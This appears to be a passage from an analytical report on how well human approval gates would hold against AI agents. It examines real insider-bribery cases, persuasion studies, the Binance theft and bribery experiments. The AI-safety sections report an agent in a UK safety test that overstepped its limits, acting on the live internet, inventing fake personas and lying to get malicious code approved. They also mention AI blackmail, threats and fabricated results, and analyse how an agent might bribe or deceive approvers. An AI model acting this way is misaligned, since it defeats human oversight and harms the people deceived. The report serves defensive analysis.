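The complaint also estimates that the bribes came to at least $500,000, according to CryptoNewz's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named*. These alleged figures fit together only loosely. At $200 each, $500,000 buys 2,500 photographs, which one person taking 200 a day would finish in under two weeks. If each of the 10,000 customers on the phone had needed a separate photograph, that phone's photographs alone would have cost $2 million, which would mean that either the hackers didn't pay for everything they received or the true total is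 far above the minimum. Whatever the total, if the price per photograph is right, a single picture earned an agent roughly a third of a month's pay.

The hackers bought access to customer data, but nobody sold them an approval. They took no passwords or private keys, the codes that control a cryptocurrency holding. They used the data to pose as Coinbase staff and trick customers into sending the money themselves. The alleged price was therefore for looking up customer data, and an agent asked to release a customer's savings might have wanted far more, or refused.

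The damage is much better documented than the bribes. Coinbase told the state of Maine that the theft affected 69,461 people. Smith (2025), in *Headaches at Coinbase*, reported that Coinbase refused the hackers' demand for $20 million and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. The total in CryptoSlate's *Coinbase claims arrest in the $355 million insider extortion scheme* is the sum of the costs Coinbase booked, $307 million in the second quarter of 2025 and $48 million in the third. Coinbase's annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026), lists $311.2 million in cash paid in 2025 for customer reimbursements and direct legal costs.

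How long the theft went unnoticed depends on which dates are used. The Maine filing dates the breach to 26 December 2024 and the discovery of insider wrongdoing to 11 May 2025. But Value the Markets' *Coinbase said cyber crooks stole customer information and demanded $20 million ransom* reports that Coinbase also told the US securities regulator it had caught agents looking at data without a business reason "in previous months". Coinbase had dismissed those agents, but that did not get the records back. If the thefts began in September 2024, about four months passed before the January layoffs and about eight before Coinbase told its customers.

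In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced that police in India had arrested a former support agent (Bloomberg, 2025, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*). Prosecutors in Brooklyn have also indicted a 23-year-old over the theft of nearly $16 million from about 100 Coinbase users by impersonation, but CryptoSlate does not connect that case to the bought records. The suit against TaskUs was still in progress in July 2026, when a federal judge cut some of its claims (Perera, 2026, *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit*).

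### A login for $2,700

C&M Software is one of eight companies that Brazil's central bank has approved to connect financial institutions to its systems, including PIX, the country's instant-payment network. In July 2025 police arrested one of C&M's IT employees after thieves used the employee's login to make fraudulent transfers. In *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*, Greig cites local reports that the employee told police about selling the login for about $2,700 in two cash payments.

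The security company Bitdefender says a stranger first approached the employee in March 2025, outside a bar in São Paulo, and knew a good deal about the employee's work. The first payment, about $925, was for the login. Two weeks later the employee allegedly took another $1,850 to help with commands on C&M's systems. The thieves then moved the money in one night.

Police estimated that more than 540 million reais (about $98 million) was stolen from at least one institution, and thought the total was probably higher. CyberInsider, a security news site, reported roughly 800 million reais ($140 million) stolen from six. Authorities froze about 270 million reais and were looking for at least four more people. The frozen money was half the police estimate, a good result for an instant-payment system, but the remainder was still far more than the $2,700 bribe.

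This employee also sold a login and some technical help, and the thieves issued the transfers themselves. In effect, they bought the ability to act as an insider, which can be more useful than a single approval because they can use it repeatedly.

### Two employees who reported the offer

In the summer of 2020, Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian visitor, travelled to Nevada several times to recruit an employee of a large company, which Fortune (2020) identifies as Tesla. He wanted the employee to put malware on the company's network so that his group could steal data and demand a ransom. Instead, the employee told the company, which promptly called the FBI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. Agents arrested Kriuchkov in Los Angeles on 22 August, before the plot had done any damage.

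In Fortune's account, the employee went to the authorities soon after hearing the plan, and the FBI was already listening when Kriuchkov offered $1 million on 18 August. Because the employee had reported the scheme before that figure came up, the case is weaker evidence than the size of the offer suggests that some people can't be bought at any likely price.

The second refusal came from Joe Tidy, a BBC reporter who covers cybercrime. In *You'll never need to work again*, he describes a message that arrived in July 2025 from someone claiming to represent Medusa, a ransomware group. The sender offered 15 per cent of any ransom for access to Tidy's work computer, then raised the offer to 25 per cent and promised a deposit of half a bitcoin, about $55,000, as a guarantee. Tidy consulted a senior editor and played along for three days.

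When Tidy stalled, the recruiter stopped negotiating. Tidy's phone began receiving requests to confirm a BBC login, about one a minute, and accepting any of them would have let the attackers in. A login confirmation is an approval gate, and the recruiter was now trying to get Tidy to approve out of annoyance or by mistake, without paying anything. Tidy called the BBC's security team, and together they cut off all of the reporter's access to BBC systems. The recruiter apologised, said the deal was still open, and deleted their account a few days later.

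Tidy was an odd target, a journalist who investigates hackers and so had a professional reason to report the conversation. Tidy also lacked the high-level access that the recruiter seems to have assumed. The consequences of failure differed too. Kriuchkov, who had turned up in person, pleaded guilty to a federal crime, while the person who wrote to Tidy lost a messaging account. An AI agent making offers by text would be in much the same position as Tidy's recruiter, though cutting off the target's access would work just as well against an AI as against a human.

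| Case | What the recruiter sought | Payment | Gain or damage | Time to discovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, from 2012 | Phone unlocks, later help installing malware | Over $1 million | $201.5 million lost | Unclear; indictment in 2017 | 12-year sentence for the recruiter |
| Coinbase and TaskUs, 2024–25 | Photographs of customer records | $200 each and at least $500,000 in total (both alleged) | $355 million in booked costs | Four to eight months, if the alleged start date is right | Dismissals; an arrest in India |
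| C&M Software, 2025 | A login and technical help | About $2,700 (reported) | $98 million to $140 million stolen, about $49 million frozen | Three to four months after the first approach | Employee arrested; at least four others sought |
| Tesla, 2020 | Installing malware | $1 million promised | None | Weeks | Recruiter arrested, pleaded guilty |
| BBC, 2025 | Access to a work computer | Up to 25 per cent of a ransom promised | A reporter temporarily cut off from work systems | Immediate | Recruiter disappeared |

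### Small bribes and large losses

The successful bribes were tiny compared with the damage, which is the strongest evidence that bribery is a cheap way past a gate. AT&T lost about 200 times what Fahd paid its staff. Coinbase's booked costs were about 700 times the complaint's minimum figure for the bribes. At C&M, even the lower estimate of the theft was about 36,000 times the reported payment.

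The break-even condition, however, depends on the recruiter's gain, not the damage. AT&T lost the payments its customers stopped making, while Fahd earned whatever people would pay for an unlocked phone. Coinbase's damage figure includes legal costs. At C&M, the freeze left the thieves with perhaps $49 million, which cuts the ratio to about 18,000.

The bribers had other expenses too. Fahd hired a software developer. A person who claimed to be one of the Coinbase hackers told Weiss and Roberts that one team bribed the agents and collected the data, then passed it to others who specialised in deceiving customers. The groups split the proceeds, according to this person.

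Even so, the price of a bribe doesn't protect much. With $49 million to gain and nothing to lose but the payment, a $2,700 bribe would be worth risking at any chance of success above about one in 18,000. If the employee had asked for a hundred times as much, the threshold would still have been only about one in 180. When a gate protects this much money, nearly all of the protection has to come from a low chance that the bribe succeeds or from severe consequences for the briber if it is exposed.

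A likely reason for the low prices is that insiders charge for what they give up and often have little idea what the buyer stands to make. The C&M employee had recently moved into a junior development role, and the TaskUs agents earned a few hundred dollars a month. None of them would have charged ten times as much just because ten times as much money moved through the same system. Better pay might raise the price somewhat, but an organisation can do more by limiting how much money or data any one person can reach.

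Advertised prices for insiders in 2026 are also low. ITPro's *The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore* reports on research by TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, into the trade on Telegram and hacking forums. Having a social-media employee lift an account ban was advertised at $1,000 to $7,000. One buyer offered $1,000 a day for a FedEx employee who could enter tracking information, and credentials for a government-linked platform were listed for a few hundred dollars. These are only asking prices. The research found that criminals seek out finance and logistics staff largely because those staff can approve transfers or falsify delivery confirmations, and Help Net Security likewise lists transaction approvals among the routine acts on sale. This evidence is more directly relevant to approval gates than the Coinbase and C&M cases are.

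The large offers to the Tesla employee and to Tidy look like an exception, but they may have been cheaper than they sound. Kriuchkov was to pay only after the employee had introduced the malware, and most of what the BBC recruiter promised would have come from a ransom the BBC had not yet paid. A recruiter can promise a lot of money if it will owe that money only if the plan works. Half a bitcoin held as a deposit would have been a more serious commitment.

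### What the known cases leave out

Three of the five cases in the table involve a successful bribe, but the true success rate could be far from 60 per cent because nobody knows how many successes and refusals go unpublished. A successful bribe becomes public only if somebody discovers it, and a refusal becomes public only if the employee reports it and somebody publishes the report.

The table's three successful bribes and two refusals are equally compatible with a very low success rate and a very high one, depending on how often each outcome comes to light. If half of all successes come to light but only one refusal in a hundred does, the three known successes stand for six real ones and the two known refusals for 200, a success rate of about 3 per cent. If only one success in twenty comes to light, because competent recruiters don't get caught, while half of all refusals do, the same five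 cases stand for 60 successes and four refusals, a success rate of about 94 per cent.

The gap between payment and damage is also larger in these cases than it usually is, because newspapers and prosecutors focus on thefts as large as $100 million. They rarely notice a $2,700 bribe that earned somebody $4,000 or bought a useless login. Some insiders must also have taken the money and done nothing, since the briber can't easily sue them. The known ratios are useful for deciding how much to spend on defence because they show how much a victim can lose, but they can't be used to estimate the return on a typical bribe.

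Another bias probably makes the prices in the table too low for an AI agent that wants its own employer's finance department to release a payment. The criminals who paid those prices could look for the cheapest insiders across many companies. A person familiar with the Coinbase incident told Weiss and Roberts that the hackers had also targeted other outsourcing firms, in some cases successfully. A ransomware group can likewise write to employees at hundreds of companies and needs only one to say yes, and a refusal at one company doesn't usually warn the next. The agent has to deal with the two or three people who can release the payment, and they may be neither poor nor unhappy.

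An agent with broader aims could choose its target, as criminals do. If it needs money or computing power and can use anyone's, it can look for the weakest approval gate among all the organisations that have what it needs. The bribery cases are a much better guide to that kind of agent.

The available survey does not solve the selection problem. ITPro cites a finding from Cifas, a British fraud-prevention body, that one person in eight has sold company logins or knows someone who has. That figure includes people who only know a seller. If each respondent would know whether any of ten other people had sold logins, and people behave independently, a true rate of about 1.2 per cent is enough to produce one in eight. Even the true rate would not show how often an offer succeeds, because nobody has counted the people who received one.

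The recruiter who approached Tidy said that deals with insiders had worked in earlier attacks, named two companies, and told him he would be surprised how many employees agreed. This may be true, but anyone trying to make a bribe seem normal would say the same, and Tidy did not confirm it. Help Net Security notes that the Intel 471 figures describe the industries in the sample and don't measure how common insider threats are.

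Another possible case came to light in early 2026, though the public record is thin. Coinbase confirmed that a contractor had improperly viewed the data of about 30 customers. TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised* suggests that criminals might have bribed this contractor too, but nobody has established that. The Russian magazine Хакер's *Представители Coinbase подтвердили утечку данных некоторых пользователей* (2026) treats the incident as separate from the TaskUs thefts. It also reports that the hacking group Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters bribed an employee of the security company CrowdStrike in 2025 for screenshots of internal systems, but doesn't give the size of the bribe.

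### Whether an AI has bribed anyone

The recruiters in these cases appear to have been human. Courts have convicted Fahd and Kriuchkov, and the C&M employee described meeting a stranger in person. In the Coinbase case, the evidence points to a loose network of English-speaking teenagers and people in their twenties. The BBC case is the least certain, because Tidy only exchanged text with the recruiter. Tidy believed the sender was a person, and nothing suggests otherwise, but a current language model could easily hold such a conversation.

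As of early December 2026, no AI agent is publicly known to have bribed an insider. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that agents with access to money could pay people to join a crime, but its nearest experimental example is blackmail, in which an AI system threatened to reveal a user's affair. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* describes a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 offered discounts to competing AI models that followed its pricing demands, and its messages included what the article calls subtle threats and bribes.

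AI agents that faced a real human gatekeeper have used methods other than bribery. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that in July 2026, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent created fake accounts to vouch for malicious code it wanted a software project to accept. A human maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* describes an agent that published an attack on a volunteer's character after the volunteer refused its code. Neither article mentions an offer of money.

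The absence of a known case is only mildly reassuring. Agents that can both spend money and contact people freely are new, and criminals who use them may prefer to handle something as delicate as a bribe themselves. An insider who receives cryptocurrency from an anonymous account has no good way to tell whether a person or a program sent it. Investigators might not be able to tell either, so they could easily record an AI's first successful bribe as an ordinary one.

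## Deceiving or persuading the approver without payment

Bribery requires a payment, which an investigator can trace, and an approver who knows that something is wrong. Deception requires neither, and fear of punishment for corruption can't restrain an approver who doesn't know that anything corrupt is happening.

Deceiving the approver instead of bribing them helps the recruiter mainly by lowering the chance of exposure. An offer of money has no innocent explanation, whereas a wrong account number on an invoice looks like a mistake, and an approver who notices it may just send the invoice back. Saving the cost of the bribe makes less difference. In the assumed case with a break-even value of $90,000, suppose the recruiter drops the $5,000 payment but has to double its other costs to $4,000 to prepare a convincing story. The break-even value falls only to $80,000. If the chance of exposure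 also falls from 40 per cent to 10 per cent, the break-even value drops to $30,000.

A recruiter who deceives an approver instead of bribing them has no accomplice. A corrupt approver skips the checks, reassures colleagues and has strong reason to hide what happened, whereas a deceived one still does the checks, so the story has to be consistent with whatever they look up. If five independent checks each have a 30 per cent chance of catching the lie, it gets past all of them about 17 per cent of the time. A deceived approver who learns the truth also has good reason to ring the bank at once, though fear of blame may delay the call, while a corrupt one benefits from delay. Giving approvers better information therefore helps against deception but not against bribery.

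A recruiter may not need to lie. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which changes people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceit. An agent might argue truthfully that a payment is urgent and that the rule against it serves no purpose in this case. Checking the facts won't protect the approver from a truthful argument. But this approver, unlike a deceived one, knows about the rule and so has reason to fear punishment.

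### The agent that wanted its code approved

The best-documented attempt by an AI to deceive an approver happened during a safety test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was testing agents on a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Roughly one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions, although most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

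This agent used one fake account to propose malicious code to a public software project and another to vouch for it. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

According to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a syndicated Reuters report, the maintainer had help from a stranger. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to, noticed the malicious code and posted a public warning. Both of the agent's accounts then insisted that the code was harmless, and Demir told Reuters that their replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He tested the code in isolation, got a second opinion from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and stood by the warning.

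According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent also claimed that the bad code was accidentally left over from private testing. Someone caught offering a bribe can't easily use an excuse like that. The agent mistakenly believed that the developer's software would give it control of a system in the exercise, so getting the approval probably wouldn't have helped it.

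AISI had made this behaviour easier in several ways. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. A mistake in some of the prompts led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its intended limits, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody was watching the runs live either. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when a general security alert went off. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

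AISI says it saw only a few events, under very specific conditions, and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also doesn't know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent thought GitHub, the site hosting the project, was more likely to be "genuinely real". Even so, the agent seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

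### One refusal, read two ways

People who think approval gates are worthless can point out that nobody told this agent to deceive anyone. It needed a human's approval and tried to get it by inventing people, which took almost no effort. The person who raised the alarm had no duty to look at the code and nearly backed down. AISI writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and that the outcome depended on human vigilance, because no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

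Defenders of approval gates can reply that this one kept the agent's code out even though most of the other safeguards were off or missing. The agent had open internet access, no misuse filters and no live supervision. GitHub also suspended its false identities, and Reuters was able to reconstruct what had happened from the record of the public argument.

Outside specialists disagreed about how alarming the incident was. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, attributes it largely to the set-up: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was also unsurprised by the attacks on real targets, given the open internet access and missing filters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that people should take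 the incident extremely seriously because similar behaviour has appeared at several developers, all of which have huge commercial incentives to prevent it.

This disagreement is about how readily agents will try to deceive people, and it leaves open how often they would succeed. One refusal can't settle the success rate, because a gate that let through half of all such attempts would still have had an even chance of stopping this one.

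The public setting probably mattered a good deal. Anyone could read the proposed code, so a student with no authority over the project caught it. The public can't see a company's payment requests, and if the finance employee believes the story, there may be nobody else to object. However, that employee can usually look up the supplier and the order, while a volunteer maintainer knows less about a stranger on GitHub. The incident is better evidence for approval steps that many people can watch than for those where one person decides in private.

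In August, AISI said it intended to have METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, review the incident independently, and that the two were still working out the scope. No review appears to be public as of early December 2026. METR has recorded 44 cases of agents defying their users' wishes, escaping from tests or fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases.

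### AI against champion debaters

There is much more evidence on how well AI can change people's minds by argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat on an unrelated subject.

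The human persuaders had a fair chance. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
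|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

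Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

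This suggests that requiring the agent to submit its case in a short form with fixed fields would be an easy precaution for an approval gate. A mild limit on length may not be enough. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested how an AI talks people out of conspiracy beliefs. Telling the AI to be brief cut its side from 1,226 words per conversation to 588 without credibly weakening the effect. Removing the facts and evidence weakened it much more.

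An experiment on covert persuasion found far smaller effects. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

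The researchers conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument about politics. Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the striking results from studies have not shown up in the real world. But an approver, unlike a voter, has to read the agent's request as part of the job, so the 21-point result may be the more relevant of the two.

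### From opinions to approvals

Even so, opinions and small donations are weak proxies for whether a trained approver would break a rule. Participants risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy and only pennies by giving away part of a £1 bonus, whereas an approver who releases money against the rules could lose their job. Participants also had no case file to consult, no colleague to ask, and no training in turning down the person they were talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to higher stakes.

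Behaviour doesn't reliably follow opinion either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, measured AI's effects on both. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as showing that these effects can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information, which are best at changing opinions, do less to get people to act.

Some of the differences favour the recruiter. Persuasion fades, and when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That matters to a political campaign, but a recruiter only needs the approver to stay persuaded until they approve the request. A deceived approver also doesn't have to be persuaded to break a rule, because approving the request appears to follow the rule.

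It's unclear how much a warning would help. In *Just the Facts*, participants who were told that the AI would try to persuade them shifted their views about as much as the rest. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a small amount of teaching gives some protection. Neither experiment tested people whose job is to refuse improper requests.

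*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, researchers connected with Anthropic, comes closer to the approver's situation because it involved professionals doing their own kind of work. Fifty experienced analysts evaluated a fictional advice programme for farms with the help of an AI agent. The analysis required four decisions on which experts could reasonably differ, such as how to measure productivity. A coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option. The analysts, who didn't know about the coin flip, went along with the agent 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

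Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had stated a preference before the agent gave its view switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed with them, and in 6 per cent when it agreed. Afterwards, more than half of the participants rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

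Both options were defensible every time, so none of these analysts broke a rule or approved anything harmful. The result is still troubling for any gate that relies on a human to judge whether something seems reasonable. If an honest agent with an arbitrary preference can settle most close calls, an agent with a hidden aim could presumably do the same, and the approver's account of the decision might not reveal it.

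Clear rules seem to leave less room for this. The agent also had a random preference about the final recommendation, but it influenced that much less. When the agent favoured extending the programme to every farm, 54 per cent of analysts backed doing so, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured the alternative. In a study with 50 people, that gap could be chance. The researchers say the agent had less influence here because the recommendation depended more directly on the numerical results and on a set threshold for the programme's effectiveness.

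But the agent had already influenced the numbers. In an exploratory analysis, its preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the programme, against 61 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Similarly, even a strict rule that the approver pays only when an invoice matches the order would protect very little if the agent had prepared both documents. The approver therefore needs at least one figure from a source the agent can't influence.

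### Months of preparation at Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest recent theft to involve deceiving employees. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it. Binance's initial findings, published five days later, describe preparations that started in June.

The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that in June, an engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a software tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's passwords, but by then the attackers had learned what the engineer did and who else was on the team. In September they approached a different engineer, who was looking for a new job, and held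 interviews for a position that didn't exist.

The interviews included a live video call, according to The Business Times' *Binance says hackers plotted US$6.3 billion heist for months*. The engineer then downloaded what looked like a test assignment onto a work computer. The download contained malware that Binance's security tools did not detect. On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two engineers on the wallet team. Nine days later they reached the service that signs transactions and spent nearly four hours emptying wallets.

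Neither account mentions a bribe or describes anyone at Binance approving the transfers. The engineer in the fake interviews thought the task was part of a job application. Someone secretly looking for another job also has a reason not to tell their employer's security team about an odd download, so the story may have discouraged a report that could have exposed the deception. After deceiving an employee outside the wallet team, the attackers could work their way to the signing service without convincing anyone that a transfer was legitimate.

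The theft is therefore poor evidence of how often approvers fall for a false request, but it shows how much effort a large enough prize will pay for. Binance said it had blocked 57 other suspected North Korean attempts in 2026. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* reports that Binance also said about half of the stolen assets had been frozen. If the thieves keep the other half, and if this was the only success in 58 comparable attempts, each attempt brought in about $54 million on average. The attempts were surely not all comparable, and other groups may have been behind some of them. Still, a few months of research and some staged interviews would cost a small fraction of that, even with people doing all the work.

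## Delay, unreliable accomplices and the chance of being caught

The thieves who robbed Binance in October 2026 prepared for months and then spent nearly four hours emptying wallets. Needing a human's help would probably slow an AI down in the same way, as defenders of approval gates argue, but the delay protects nothing unless somebody notices the preparation.

### What a delay is worth

An agent can prepare a payment in seconds, while a human approver may not look at it for hours. Those hours help only if someone can spot the problem and stop the payment before it goes out. Suppose a problem is equally likely to come to light at any moment and takes T hours on average to do so. The chance that someone notices it during a delay of D hours is then

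1 − e^(−D/T)

In the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026, about three days passed before anyone noticed what the agents were doing. If the average detection time were 72 hours, the chance of catching the problem during a four-hour wait for approval would be about 5 per cent, rising to 28 per cent for a full day's wait. If detection took one hour on average, the chance during a four-hour wait would be 98 per cent. An organisation with poor monitoring therefore gains little from slow approvals.

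The delay also has to come at the right time. Recruiting an insider may take weeks, but a recruited insider can approve a request within seconds. At C&M Software, the thieves first approached the insider months before the theft, which took one night. A fixed waiting period after approval avoids this problem, as long as the approver can't waive it.

Waiting is only a small disadvantage for an agent, since it draws no wages and can keep many requests open at once. A delay matters mainly if the agent's task has a deadline or the company shuts the agent down when the task ends.

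Bank transfers provide the best evidence that quick action can undo an approval. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau's recovery team tried to freeze $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers from 3,900 incidents in 2025, and banks froze $679 million, or 58 per cent. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives a rate of 61 per cent for transfers within the United States. Subtracting these domestic transfers from the total leaves a rate of about 52 per cent for transfers abroad.

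These figures don't show what an average victim gets back. In the same year the FBI received 24,768 complaints about business e-mail compromise alone, a fraud in which criminals use hacked or imitated e-mail accounts to redirect payments. It passes a case to the receiving bank only if the case meets certain criteria. The FBI tells anyone who discovers a fraudulent transfer that "time is of the essence", but many victims probably report too late for a freeze to be worth trying.

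For a delay to help, somebody also needs the power to act. In August 2025 a group of home buyers sent more than $449,000 to a fraudulent account after receiving an e-mail that appeared to come from their lawyers. Their real lawyers tried to contact the receiving bank, without success. When the FBI asked for a freeze, the bank found the full amount still in the account.

Thieves can also move quickly. The FBI says that criminals who take over an account may send 50 or more transfers at once to accounts at several banks. A defender then has to reach each bank before the money moves on.

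### Bargains that no court will enforce

Neither side can enforce a bribe in court, so an insider can take the money and do nothing, or a recruiter can refuse to pay once the job is done. Experiments suggest that such bargains often survive, even though neither side should agree to one if both expect to be cheated.

In *An Experimental Bribery Game*, Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999) paired students at the University of Bonn for 30 rounds. One student played the briber and the other the official, although the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each round, the briber could send up to nine tokens, which the experimenters tripled if the official accepted. The official then chose between an option that gave each of them 36 tokens and one that gave the briber 56 and the official 30.

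An official who cared only about money would keep the bribe and choose the first option. A briber who expected this would send nothing, and in theory the same reasoning applies to every round. But bribers offered an average of 4.6 tokens, and officials chose the briber's preferred option 65 per cent of the time. Bribers also tended to send more after an official had done them a favour. These results hardly changed when each favour cost the other students in the room a total of 48 tokens.

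In another version, each accepted bribe carried a 0.3 per cent chance of exposure, in which case both players lost all their earnings and took no further part. Over 30 rounds, this adds up to 8.6 per cent, low enough that corruption was still profitable on average. Even so, the average offer fell to 2.9 tokens, and officials chose the briber's option only 44 per cent of the time. Most students underestimated how quickly a small risk adds up, so the threat might have deterred them more if they had understood it.

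An AI recruiter may not fear exposure, which would remove part of this effect. But Abbink and colleagues found that officials facing the risk also turned down more bribes, including generous ones, and that part of the deterrent should remain whether or not the briber fears being caught. The experiment had only 18 pairs in each version and put no real careers at stake, so it is better evidence that a small risk deters people than of how much it deters them.

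The two players kept their bargains because they expected to meet again. In the last few rounds, both bribes and favours fell. A recruiter who needs only one approval faces similar conditions from the start, because the insider has no future bribes to lose.

Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2016), in *Bribery*, studied what happens when an official keeps a bribe only if he delivers the favor. Two students each wrote a joke, and a third, the referee, chose which of them would win $10. Each writer could put a bribe of up to $5 in the envelope with the joke. In one version, the referee kept the winner's bribe and returned the loser's. In the other, the referee kept both bribes whatever the decision. Separate raters who knew nothing about the bribes judged which jokes were better.

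| | Referee keeps only the winner's bribe | Referee keeps both bribes |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe | $2.80 | $0.90 |
| Higher bribe won | 86% | 64% |
| Better joke won | 57% | 90% |

Most referees whose pay depended on their decision chose the higher bribe, while most of those who got the money either way chose the better joke. In the second group, 64 per cent also chose the higher bribe, but that could be chance. The researchers conclude that greed drove the corrupt decisions more than any wish to return a favour. Each version had only 20 referees, though a further experiment with shoppers tasting pineapples in an Indian market gave similar results.

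Raising the referee's flat fee from $5 to $20 made no clear difference, and the higher bribe still won 88 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence about whether higher salaries would protect an organisation's approvers from bribery, because a referee who took a bribe had no job to lose. When the researchers replaced the jokes with a task that had a countable score, the better performer won 83 per cent of the time, even though the referee kept only the winner's bribe. An approver may find it harder to justify a corrupt decision when the right answer is easy to check.

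### Finding a partner who won't cheat

People willing to cheat an employer may also be willing to cheat an accomplice. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma* (2024), Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues credit this problem to the sociologist Diego Gambetta and test it on 378 students in Rome.

Students in groups of six could take a safe payment of two units or pair up with somebody. In each pair, the first student privately rolled a die and reported a number. The second saw that report, rolled, and reported another. If the numbers matched, each earned that amount, so two dishonest students could earn six units each by both reporting a six. But if the second student reported a five after the first reported a six, the second took all 11 units and the first got nothing.

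When students knew only what their current partner had reported in the previous round, the second student double-crossed the first in 37 per cent of pairings. The figure was 39 per cent when a symbol also identified the partner, and 31 per cent when everyone could see what each member of the group had reported. Making the reports public had a much bigger effect on how often both students reported a six, which happened in 39 per cent of pairings, compared with 9 to 12 per cent in the other two versions.

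By chance, the public version had far more students who had taken part in such experiments before, and its students had also reported higher rolls when playing alone. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for both. Students who reported higher rolls when alone were also more likely to double-cross a partner later, which fits Gambetta's worry.

An AI agent writing from a new account has no public history, so the insider can't tell whether it has ever paid anyone. The agent also can't easily tell whether the insider will deliver. It could build a reputation by using the same account for many deals, but investigators could then link those deals.

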